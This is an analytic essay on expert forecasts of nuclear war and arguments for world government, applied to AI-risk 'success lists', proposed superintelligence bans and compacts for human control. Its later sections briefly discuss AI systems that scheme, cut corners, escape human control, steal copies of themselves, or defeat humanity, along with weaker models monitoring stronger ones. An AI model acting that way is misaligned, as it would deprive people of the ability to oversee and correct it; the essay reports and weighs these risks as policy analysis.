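*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collects earlier surveys, including Lugar's, and reports the largest one so far. The participants were 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. They completed two surveys a month apart, and the typical participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5%, the median superforecaster at 1%, and a sample of the American public at 10%.

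The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run that study, had asked about a larger catastrophe in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a set of forecasts from the same year, put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. Its forecasters thought this was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War and considered an accident or false alarm the most likely cause.

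| Date and forecasters | Event | Median or overall estimate | Approximate annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 experts on catastrophic risk | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
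| 2022, forecasters on Russia and Ukraine | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | At least 10 million killed before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differ. One bomb dropped on an army would count as use in combat but would fall far short of killing 10 million people, so the first two rows should be higher than the rest. But the experts and superforecasters in the 2024 study answered the same question and differed by a factor of five. The more worried participants pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the collapse of arms control and new military technology. The others stressed how long deterrence had worked and how much safety mechanisms had improved. Historians who credit luck and those who credit safeguards disagree in roughly the same way.

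The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all the nuclear powers would reduce the risk by a quarter, and that six such measures together would halve it.

These numbers are judgments rather than measurements. People reached them by weighing history, their knowledge of how governments work and each other's opinions, and such estimates can differ enormously for rare events. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a Londoner's chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack during the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so and concerned much more common events, so it is hard to know how well their skill extends to nuclear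 war. Reaching 2045 without a catastrophe will hardly settle who was right, because the superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance and the experts gave it 95%.

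## Is a world state still needed in the long run?

In 1947 Szilard said that *permanent* peace required a world government, and nothing since has proved him wrong. Several scholars of international relations still hold some version of this view. They accept that humanity has survived for 81 years without a world state, but they don't think it can do so forever.

### Craig's case for a monopoly of force

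Campbell Craig, a political scientist at Cardiff University, makes the argument most directly in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019). He starts from the fact that several states have nuclear weapons and no authority above them can prevent their use. Scholars call this lack of a common government "anarchy". Since nobody can disinvent the weapons, Craig concludes that anarchy must end. He wants a "Weberian" world state, after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined a state by its monopoly on legitimate force. At a minimum, only this state would hold the weapons needed to wage war.

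Craig asks for so much because a few nuclear missiles are easy to hide and could decide a war. No government will scrap its last missiles unless it is certain its rivals have done the same and cannot rebuild. Inspectors alone can't provide that certainty, and a body able to disarm a great power by force would have to be stronger than any great power. Craig's main evidence is from 1946, when the American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected even a 99 per cent guarantee, although the Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb.

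This is good evidence that complete disarmament would require something close to a world state, but it doesn't show that safety requires complete disarmament. Craig thinks safety does require it, because deterrence would have to work for ever. His earlier essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who complained that deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan", roughly from now until "the death of the sun". The sun has about five billion years left. For an even chance of lasting that long, deterrence would have to keep the annual risk of nuclear war below about one in seven billion, which is hopeless. But a world state would also have to survive five billion years of rebellions and disputed successions, and the Roman Empire never went much longer than a century without a civil war.

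Craig also infers too much from his definition of anarchy as a condition in which major war is possible. He concludes that a nuclear war will come sooner or later, which follows only if the annual risk never falls towards zero. Some scholars hope the risk will fall that far as people come to see nuclear war as absurd. Craig answers that people who change their minds once can change them back. This is true, but it also applies to the subjects of a world state.

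### Morgenthau changes his mind

Hans Morgenthau, a German-born professor at the University of Chicago, was the leading "realist" of his time, a scholar who saw world politics as a contest for power between states. In 1947 he described a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster". In 1957 he told a Senate subcommittee that effective general disarmament amounted to establishing a world government, and by about 1960 he thought the danger of nuclear war pointed to "the merger of all national sovereignties into one world state". According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Niebuhr, who had called world government an illusion in 1949, reached the same conclusion at about the same time. Craig attributes Morgenthau's change of mind to the hydrogen bomb, long-range missiles and the crises of the late 1950s and early 1960s.

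Neither man could say how to create a world state. Morgenthau held that rivals would not disarm until they had settled their contest for power, and that the United States and the Soviet Union could not do so by negotiation. He saw the alternatives as surrender or a war of conquest, so he recommended diplomacy and modest arms control. In *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy* (1964), he complained that people still acted through institutions that belonged to "an age that has passed", but he never worked out a plan for replacing them.

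He expected the contest to end when one system proved better at meeting people's basic needs, which is roughly what happened by 1991. For some years afterwards, the rivalry he had identified as the obstacle was much weaker. The United States and Russia made deep cuts in their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads, and neither proposed a world state. Governments evidently had other reasons besides rivalry for wanting to keep their weapons and their independence.

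### Wendt's claim that a world state will come

Einstein said in 1947 that world government was certain to come in time. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt tries to explain why. He guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years, though he says his theory doesn't depend on the guess.

Wendt concedes that fear of nuclear war is not enough to bring about a world state. Deterrence protects states well enough that they may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. He therefore adds a second force, the desire of people and nations for recognition, which means having others accept that they have rights. As long as governments can go to war, they can kill foreigners just for belonging to the wrong country, so nobody's recognition is secure.

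In Wendt's account, states that treat each other purely as enemies eventually either conquer their rivals or exhaust themselves and recognise each other's sovereignty, as European states did in 1648. They go on fighting limited wars, but these become more destructive as weapons improve, and people object to dying in them. States then give up war among themselves, discover that an occasional aggressor still threatens them, and promise to defend one another. Any of them can withdraw that promise, so they make it binding under a world authority. The great powers have the least to gain from this and hold out longest, until the spread of destructive weapons makes them vulnerable too.

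The resulting state could be quite loose. It might use national armies under a common command and have no single leader. Wendt thinks a completed European Union on a world scale would count as a world state.

Wendt's most striking evidence is an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. But the number of states rose in the twentieth century, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. Wendt replies that colonised peoples had to win recognition before they could willingly join anything larger. He may be right, but if both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it is hard to see what historical evidence could count against it.

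Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little except death is beyond the power of human choice. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, asks whether a world state, even if it is inevitable, will arrive in time to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. The chance of getting through another 150 years without a nuclear war is 86% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and 22% if it is 1%.

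A world state could be inevitable without being necessary for survival. If one first appears in 2150, humanity will already have survived two centuries of nuclear weapons without it.

### Repair, reform or revolution

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees with Craig that nuclear weapons and the present system of states are a fatal combination, but he doesn't want a world state. He sorts answers to the nuclear problem into three groups:

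- *Repair* treats nuclear weapons as the latest in a long line of new weapons. Each state should protect itself with better strategy and better forces.
- *Reform* relies on deterrence, with diplomacy and arms control to make it safer. States remain sovereign.
- *Revolution* holds that the weapons have changed the human situation so much that survival requires a fundamental change in world political order. Deudney calls this view nuclear one-worldism.

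He gives six reasons for thinking that the case for revolution has become stronger over the nuclear age:

1. A large nuclear war would do more harm than people once knew. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, killing billions of people and possibly everyone.
2. The Cuban missile crisis came closer to nuclear war than people realised at the time.
3. The record of accidents makes an unintended explosion look more likely.
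4. Research on human reasoning suggests that leaders are more likely to stumble into a nuclear war, and less able to control one.
5. Terrorists, cults or criminal gangs might obtain a weapon.
6. Keeping nuclear forces ready for use has made governments more secretive and less democratic.

The discovery about soot, known as nuclear winter, is the most important of these. Einstein thought in 1945 that a third of humanity might survive an atomic war and rebuild, and nuclear winter makes that less likely. But it probably also makes nuclear war itself less likely, because the soot would harm the attacker even if the other country couldn't retaliate.

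Cuba, accidents and human error show that the danger was greater than many people believed later in the Cold War, but not necessarily greater than people believed in 1945, when many expected a nuclear war within years. Terrorists have not used a nuclear weapon in 81 years, though that may not last. The harm to democracy is real, but a world state with a nuclear monopoly might do the same harm.

### Deudney's alternative

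In the 1940s, according to Deudney, almost everyone who wanted a revolution in world order wanted a world state. They proposed many checks on its power, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. In a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, he also argued that a world state can't be formed in the ways states usually have been, by conquest or by uniting against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a rival but hard to conquer one, and the world as a whole has no outside enemy.

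He proposes that governments deepen arms control step by step until they form a nuclear union, which members could leave. The union would bar everyone, including its own officials, from keeping nuclear weapons deployed.

The plan starts with the uranium and plutonium suitable for bombs. All of it would roughly fill a school gymnasium, and its radiation makes it easier to detect. Governments would make a full inventory, stop producing plutonium and reduce the total. Each would keep some means of rebuilding its weapons at heavily protected sites, which the others would monitor. If one government began to rearm, the rest could do the same. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had relied on a similar balance when they proposed spreading atomic plants among many countries.

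Deudney would also open weapons laboratories to foreign scientists, require more than one authority to approve any nuclear use, and make leaders personally liable under criminal law. He even suggests that countries might occasionally explode a nuclear weapon together in a remote place, with the officials responsible for these weapons sitting as close as is safe, so that they don't forget what the weapons do.

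### Would America's rivals accept it?

Craig thinks Deudney's order would turn into American rule. Somebody would have to inspect every country and deal with cheats, and in 2019 Craig thought only the United States had the power to do so. Deudney had also written, with the political scientist John Ikenberry, in favour of the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". In Craig's view, Russia and China would refuse to join, as Stalin had refused the Baruch Plan. The members would then have to stay armed against them, leaving the world much as it is now. Craig argues that if Deudney preferred to wait for Russia and China to become liberal, he could not also call the problem urgent.

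Craig's second objection is harder to answer. A regime strong enough to stop every government from hiding a bomb would need many of the powers of a state, and a weaker one would not persuade anyone to disarm.

The two men's articles appeared in the same journal issue. Beardsworth, Behr and Luke (2019) introduced the issue with *The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century*, which raised the possibility that no arrangement could govern nuclear weapons. Deudney's article, which Lewis-Jones quotes, comes closest to a reply. He argues that all states want to survive, whatever their ideology, and that they are far more likely to agree to verified mutual cuts than to give a central body decisive military power.

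His later plan also avoids part of the objection, because it has no central nuclear force for the Americans to control. But it doesn't solve the problem of hidden weapons. If one country secretly kept ten bombs and its rivals needed weeks to rebuild theirs, it could threaten them in the meantime.

Craig's objection is even more damaging to his own proposal. If Russia and China would refuse American-led inspection, they would hardly give their weapons to a world army without knowing who would command it. The United States would refuse for the same reason. Craig accepts that a world state could not be American-led and that the great powers would have to compromise, but he does not explain what would make them compromise. Lewis-Jones points out that the United States now faces two rivals of nearly equal strength. A new regime might therefore look less American than Craig feared, but three wary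 governments would have to agree to it.

### The case for keeping deterrence

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist after Morgenthau, thought deterrence had already largely solved the problem. In a 1981 paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that leaders had often started wars because they misjudged their chances of winning. He thought nuclear weapons made that mistake much less likely, because even a poor judge of military strength can see that losing several cities would outweigh almost any gain. Waltz therefore thought that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make the world safer.

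If he was right, abolishing national arsenals would remove the main reason for peace between great powers. Some evidence supports him. India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and again in 2025, but stopped well short of full-scale war both times. His argument is weaker for accidents and for misunderstandings like the one aboard the submarine B-59.

A world state might also be worse than the danger it removed. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains Kant's concern that a world tyranny would leave no other states to defeat the tyrant or take in people who flee. The essay borrows a reply from Deudney, that rulers often justify repression by pointing to foreign enemies, and a world government would have none. But it would always have a reason to search everyone's laboratories and cellars for hidden bombs, and a ruler could abuse that reason just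 as easily.

Wendt thinks a world tyranny would not last, because its subjects would fight for recognition. But it might last for generations if it held all the major weapons. That possibility weakens any promise of permanent safety, since governments can kill their own people in enormous numbers.

Moving to a world state would also be dangerous. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz wrote that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war", because everyone would want to control it. Craig admits that the change needed to end the danger of nuclear war could make such a war more likely.

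Suppose that creating a world state carried a 10% chance of nuclear war but reduced the annual risk to 0.01% afterwards. If the annual risk without a world state is 1%, creating one would improve the overall chance of avoiding nuclear war over any period longer than about 11 years. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the period would have to be longer than about 117 years.

### What could count against the long-run claim?

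The long-run claim sets no date, so further years of peace will count against it only slowly. But other evidence could weaken it. If the nuclear powers dismantled their arsenals under mutual inspection and stayed disarmed for several generations, Craig would be wrong that only a world state can make disarmament work. If relations between the United States, Russia and China became as friendly as those between Britain and France, his view of anarchy would also look doubtful. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, and no world state governs them, yet hardly anyone expects them to fight each other.

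A defender of world government could answer that Britain and France might become enemies again in 300 years. That is possible, but a world state could also collapse. A world state is still, as it was in 1946, at best one way to make the risk very small and keep it there, and nobody has shown that it is the only way.

The urgency of 1946 depended on the belief that little time was left, as well as the long-run claim that permanent safety requires a world state. Someone who believes only the long-run claim could reasonably wait for a better moment. Suppose that 20 years of improving relations would cut the danger involved in creating a world state from 10% to 5%. Waiting would be worth it if the annual risk of nuclear war were 0.1%, which would add about a 2% chance of war over that period, but not if the annual risk were 1%, which would add about 18%.

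Craig insists that governments must act before a nuclear war, because afterwards it would be too late. Wendt suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war might push states towards unity. Deudney once thought that any nuclear use might lead to reform, but by 2016 he was less confident and feared that it would lead to more arms racing and further use. These doubts are a good reason not to wait for a disaster, but they don't show how soon one is likely.

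Evidence of urgency has to come from particular dangers. Lewis-Jones cites a wargame of an American–Chinese war over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. That result is alarming, but it concerns what might happen after such a war began, not how likely one is. Governments could respond to this danger much faster than they could build a world state, for example by adopting the measures that the median nuclear expert in the 2024 survey expected to halve the risk. Halving a constant risk would double the average time before a catastrophe, though it would not make anyone permanently safe.

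## What does the case show about lists of what must go right with AI?

The claim that humanity can survive a new technology only under certain conditions has returned with artificial intelligence. Some researchers who worry about AI have drawn up success lists of conditions that must all hold for advanced AI to turn out well. Like the atomic scientists of 1946, they know the technology better than most of the people they are warning, and many of them think there is little time.

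### Soares's list

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was studying the dangers of AI before most of today's AI companies existed. In July 2022, he published an unusually explicit list of what must go right with AI. In that paper, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the whole range of human mental abilities. The estimate covered only failures of alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and did not include the additional risk from deliberate misuse.

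His conditions fall into three groups:

- *The state of the world.* There has to be some way of using early AGI that keeps the world from being destroyed. A leading organisation has to know of it, accept it and have enough time to build and align its system, and governments must not get in the way.
- *Technical alignment.* Researchers have to spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without a real AGI to study. AI developers have to build their work into the systems.
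- *The conduct of the developers.* The first teams to have AGI must care about alignment, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

Soares gave sixteen main conditions and said there were more. The word "disjunctive" in his title refers to the logic of such a list. If survival requires A *and* B *and* C, then the failure of A *or* B *or* C is enough for ruin, so a pessimist does not have to predict any particular disaster. Soares described survival as the narrow target in answer to some readers who had thought he was predicting a narrow, unlikely chain of events that ended in catastrophe.

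Soares called the list a toy model and admitted exceptions. Some conditions trade off against each other, so a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor international coordination. People might also avoid the problem altogether, for instance by copying a human brain into a computer before anyone builds AGI. So he claimed that many of the sixteen conditions had to hold, and that this was very unlikely, but not that each one was necessary.

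A commenter on the post objected that Soares had left out a premise, namely that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. The objection is a good one, because if people could contain a misaligned system or recover from its attack, they would not need to get alignment right the first time. Another commenter defended the premise with the example of Go, in which a program that had played against itself for about 72 hours surpassed 2,500 years of human study, but admitted that this was not a proof. The example shows how fast a machine can overtake people at one task, but winning a conflict in the physical world takes more than skill at a game.

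### The demand for a ban

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a simpler claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about artificial superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Their central claim is that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They therefore want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

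The book's website has a detailed version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took in 2023. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities that a new international agency could monitor. A 15-member council would run the agency, mostly by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto.

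MIRI's own team published a revised plan that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), this version starts with the United States and China, whose representatives would decide by unanimous consent, so each would have a veto. Baruch had tried to take the veto away from the great powers in 1946. The two countries would do much of the checking with their own intelligence services. As a last resort, members could attack a facility developing superintelligence.

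In the terms of the 1940s, this is international control rather than world government, because states would give up one line of research and stay sovereign in everything else. On the book's website, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* likewise argues that banning one more technology would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did.

The book's argument has two steps. The first is that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, which would make not building it that way necessary for survival. The history of the bomb cannot refute this, since it is a claim about AI. The second step is that only a treaty can stop people from building it, which parallels the claim that only a world government could stop nuclear war. Nobody disputed in 1946 that avoiding an atomic war would be a very good thing. If the advocates of world government were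 mistaken, it was in thinking that there was only one way to avoid it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not always insist on the second step. The preamble to their draft treaty affirms "the necessity of urgent, coordinated, and sustained international action", but Soares described several lines of defence in a conversation with the Carnegie Endowment's Jon Bateman (Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*). The first is that every government realises that building superintelligence is against its own interest. The second is a monitored treaty, the third is sabotage of the kind that delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and open force is the last resort. All except the second could work without a treaty. Like Brodie in 1946, Soares is describing how fear might restrain governments with no authority above them.

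They also cite the nuclear record as evidence that treaties and enforcement can work. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, they note that there has been no large nuclear war, "contrary to many experts' predictions in the wake of World War II", and add that another eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book cites the Cold War and the repair of the ozone layer as crises that humanity handled well.

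This is a fair use of the record, since treaties did help. But many of those experts had also said that humanity must accept a particular remedy or perish, and the same eighty years suggest they were too confident. Yudkowsky and Soares can take encouragement from the treaties without contradicting themselves, but they still have to explain why their own warning is more reliable.

According to a hostile review in The Spectator, enforcing the ban could itself start a nuclear war. If so, that is a strong reason to enforce the ban differently or not at all, but it does not show that humanity could survive without a ban. Likewise, the fear in the 1940s that a world government might become a tyranny did not show that survival was possible without one.

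### The calls of 2026

More people called for international limits on AI in 2026, and most of them made weaker claims. MIRI's summary, published in May, says that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe", which is weaker than saying that everyone will die. Einstein's warnings also varied in strength between his interviews and his articles.

MIRI also describes a gradual route to its agreement. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines between officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits they could verify. The annotations to the earlier draft treaty had advised against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. Einstein made the same argument against gradualism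 in 1945.

In June a retiring member of the House of Lords, who had spent much of a long career on nuclear risks, wrote for RUSI that superintelligent AI was a threat "analogous in scale to that of nuclear war". An essay in the magazine Persuasion called for the United States to ban superintelligence at home and seek an international prohibition. It warned that within a few years building one might take so little computing power that nobody could monitor it. This resembles the scientists' warning that it would be too late to control the bomb once other countries had it.

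On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen them as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

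The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on a basic principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", as the Prime Minister's Office put it. He read out a letter, reproduced in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, in which Britain's AI Security Institute reported that companies were using AI to build their next models but called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for people to be able to intervene, companies to report incidents, and independent safety checks.

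Neither Altman and Brockman nor Burnham said that humanity would perish without their scheme. Burnham's "must" expresses a principle. Someone can believe that people must stay in control because losing control would be terrible in itself, even if everyone survived. Control is then part of what it means for AI to turn out well, and nothing could replace it. If a list includes human control for this reason, history could not refute that item, because it is not a forecast. The Manchester Compact, however, is a means of keeping control, and other means could replace it.

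Others want governments to build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the pros and cons of a joint project and drafts a treaty for one. A ban resembles outlawing atomic bombs, while a joint project is closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, under which an international authority would have done the dangerous work itself.

| Proposal | What has to happen | Does it claim necessity? |
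|---|---|---|
| The 2022 list | Sixteen conditions in three groups | Largely, but some can make up for others |
| The 2025 book | Nobody builds superintelligence with present methods | Yes |
| The book's draft treaty | A worldwide ban with monitored chips | Yes, in the preamble |
| MIRI's 2026 summary | An agreement led by the United States and China | No, catastrophe is only the likeliest outcome |
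| OpenAI's limits | Companies agree on limits and show that safeguards work | No |
| The Manchester Compact | Human oversight, incident reports, independent checks | Only for human control, as a principle |
| A joint AGI project | Governments develop AGI together | No |

### Arguing by elimination

The atomic scientists who thought world government was the only way to survive reached that view mostly by elimination. They expected secrecy, defence and ordinary treaties to fail, which left world government. Such an argument depends on considering every alternative, and they missed some. Humanity has survived for 81 years without a world government through deterrence, limited treaties, safer weapons, a norm against nuclear use and some luck. Viner and Brodie had described deterrence by 1946, so at least one alternative was foreseeable at the time. But nobody foresaw the whole combination, parts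 of which relied on later inventions such as satellites.

At most, the nuclear case shows that able experts mistook the one remedy they could see for the only one that existed. Knowing a danger well does not make someone good at listing the ways to avoid it. The physicists were right that the secret of the bomb could not be kept and nearly right about when the Soviet Union would have one, but they were much worse at predicting how governments would behave afterwards.

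This suggests treating some claims on lists of what must go right with more caution than others. Alignment researchers are writing about their own subject when they explain what makes a system hard to align. Their claims about what companies and governments must do call for more caution because, like the physicists' claims about sovereignty, they fall outside their field. For example, Soares thought it very likely that success required either that only one organisation could build AGI for several years, or that all the organisations able to build it were very cautious and friendly towards each other. The United States and the Soviet Union met neither description after 1949 and still avoided nuclear war. Whether rival AI developers could manage something similar depends partly on technical differences between the two technologies.

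Soares argued against trusting in solutions from outside one's own field. He wrote that engineers know technical safety work is in poor shape but imagine that policymakers have the problem under control, while policymakers imagine that engineers do. This is plausible, and it would make people too optimistic. But the physicists of 1945 were too pessimistic about the field they knew least.

Several possible substitutes for a ban already have supporters. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast AI models could watch more capable ones for signs of malice, that tighter security could stop an AI from stealing a copy of itself, and that each generation of AI could help make the next one safer. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay by a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, argues that today's models cut corners or misread instructions but do not secretly work together towards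 a goal of their own. As long as that is true, developers can use one model to catch another's failures.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that methods tested on weak systems may fail on the first system strong enough to kill everyone. The essay on 2030 admits that scheming may appear as models become more capable. These substitutes are roughly where deterrence was in 1946. Somebody has described them and they make sense on paper, but nobody knows whether they will work.

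### Four conditions at even odds

A simple calculation shows how much substitutes could matter. Suppose that AI turns out well only if four conditions hold, that each has a 50% chance, and that they are independent, so that one holding makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that all four hold is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

Now suppose that whenever a condition fails, there is a 30% chance that something else does the same job. Each job then gets done with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the chance that all four get done is

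0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

More generally, with *n* independent conditions that each hold with probability *p*, and a chance *s* of a substitute for each one that fails, the chance of success is

(*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*)^*n*

The result depends heavily on *s*, which nobody knows:

| Chance of a substitute for each failure | Chance of success with four conditions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
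| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 70% | 52% |
| 90% | 81% |

A 30% chance of a substitute for each failure nearly triples the chance of success, but disaster remains much more likely. That chance would have to be about 68% for success and disaster to be equally likely. Someone who overlooks substitutes will therefore be too pessimistic, but may still expect disaster after accounting for them.

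The error grows with the length of the list. With sixteen conditions at 50% each, the chance of success is about 1 in 65,000 without substitutes and about 1 in 1,000 with them. Soares did not get his estimate by multiplying this way. He had warned others about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a middling probability and multiplies them until the event looks impossible. He expected readers to accuse him of much the same thing, and agreed that his conditions were correlated.

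#### What correlation does

Conditions are correlated if they tend to hold or fail together. A company that takes warning signs seriously is probably also better at guarding its secrets. In the extreme case, where all four conditions hold or fail together, the chance of success without substitutes is 50% instead of 6%.

In this extreme case, substitutes add almost nothing to the overall chance if they are independent of each other. When the conditions fail, all four fail at once, and each needs its own substitute. The chance of getting all four substitutes is 0.3^4, or less than 1%, so the overall chance rises only from 50% to 50.4%. If one substitute could replace all four conditions, the overall chance would be 65%.

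For a less extreme case, suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, with each condition having an 80% chance of holding, or incompetent, with each having a 20% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is now about 21%. If each failed condition has a 30% chance of being replaced by a substitute, that figure rises to 29%. Correlation raises both figures but shrinks the gain from substitutes.

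Soares accepted that correlation makes success more likely than multiplication suggests. But he thought the conditions would mostly fail together, because people and institutions were not competent enough. He cited the American government's response to COVID-19, in which, he said, it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. If the chance of living in the competent world is 10%, the chance of success in the example is about 4% without substitutes and 9% with them. Someone could therefore believe in substitutes and still put the chance of ruin above 90%.

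Much depends on whether the substitutes need the same competence as the conditions they replace. On the space shuttle Challenger, a backup failed for the same reason as the part it was backing up. Two rubber rings sealed each joint of the booster rockets, so that the second could hold if the first did not. On 28 January 1986, the cold stiffened both rings in one joint, hot gas burned through, and all seven astronauts died.

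Deterrence required leaders to fear for their lives and cities, but not to be wise or trust each other. It could therefore work despite the distrust that had prevented international control. Soares's first line of defence against superintelligence would also rely on fear. But leaders could see what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas they would have to accept the danger of superintelligence mostly on the strength of an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this, since their case that countries would keep to a treaty depends on leaders understanding the threat.

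### One chosen case

The 30% in the example is invented, and we cannot get a better figure from the nuclear case because it is only one case. People also use it to argue about substitutes because it has ended well so far.

Suppose someone doesn't know how often a substitute turns up when the world fails to meet a condition that experts called necessary, and considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The average of those rates is 50%. If they pick one past case at random and find that a substitute did turn up, Bayes' theorem raises the average to 67%. But if they went looking for a case with a substitute, they would probably have found one unless the rate was close to zero. The average then stays at about 50%, and they learn only that substitutes sometimes exist.

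In the nuclear case, as in the AI debate, eminent scientists feared for human survival and demanded international control, so nobody chose the case only because humanity survived without a world government. But if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, surviving writers would now cite the same scientists to show what happens when governments ignore a warning.

In other cases, no substitute turned up for what experts said was needed. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Their managers overruled them, and nothing else protected the shuttle from the cold. The ozone layer, which Soares often cites, doesn't help estimate how often substitutes turn up. Governments banned the chemicals that were depleting it, so nobody found out what would have happened without the ban.

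A better estimate would require a list of past warnings, compiled without regard to how they ended. For each warning, the researcher would record whether experts called a condition necessary, whether it was met and what followed. Even then, cases in which failure meant a burst dam or a lost spacecraft might be weak evidence about a danger to all of humanity.

### Missing conditions

Success lists can also leave out necessary conditions, which makes success less likely and can offset the effect of substitutes. In the worked example, adding two conditions with the same odds and the same chance of a substitute would lower the probability of success from 18% to about 7.5%, close to the original estimate.

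The atomic scientists also said little about accidents and false alarms, even though a world government with its own atomic bombs would have needed locks and codes too.

Soares said that his list was incomplete. Altman and Brockman have since argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, and if keeping control is part of a good outcome, a world could meet all of Soares's conditions for alignment and still fail. The essay on 2030 is concerned with other failures, in which a few people use obedient AI to seize power, or many smaller problems combine into a disaster with no single cause. It also warns that measures against one danger can make another worse. For example, restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations may prevent misuse but concentrates power.

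### Helpful without being necessary

A condition can be well worth meeting even if it is not necessary. In the worked example, making one of the four conditions certain raises the chance of success from 18% to 27%, even though each condition has possible substitutes. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably improved the odds of avoiding nuclear war, even if humanity might have avoided it without the treaty.

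The case for a treaty on superintelligence also does not depend on the claim that everyone will die without one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. Soares told Bateman that if a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing, people would close it and build a better one, whatever the benefits of keeping it open. Someone who accepts this argument can think humanity would probably survive without a treaty and still want one.

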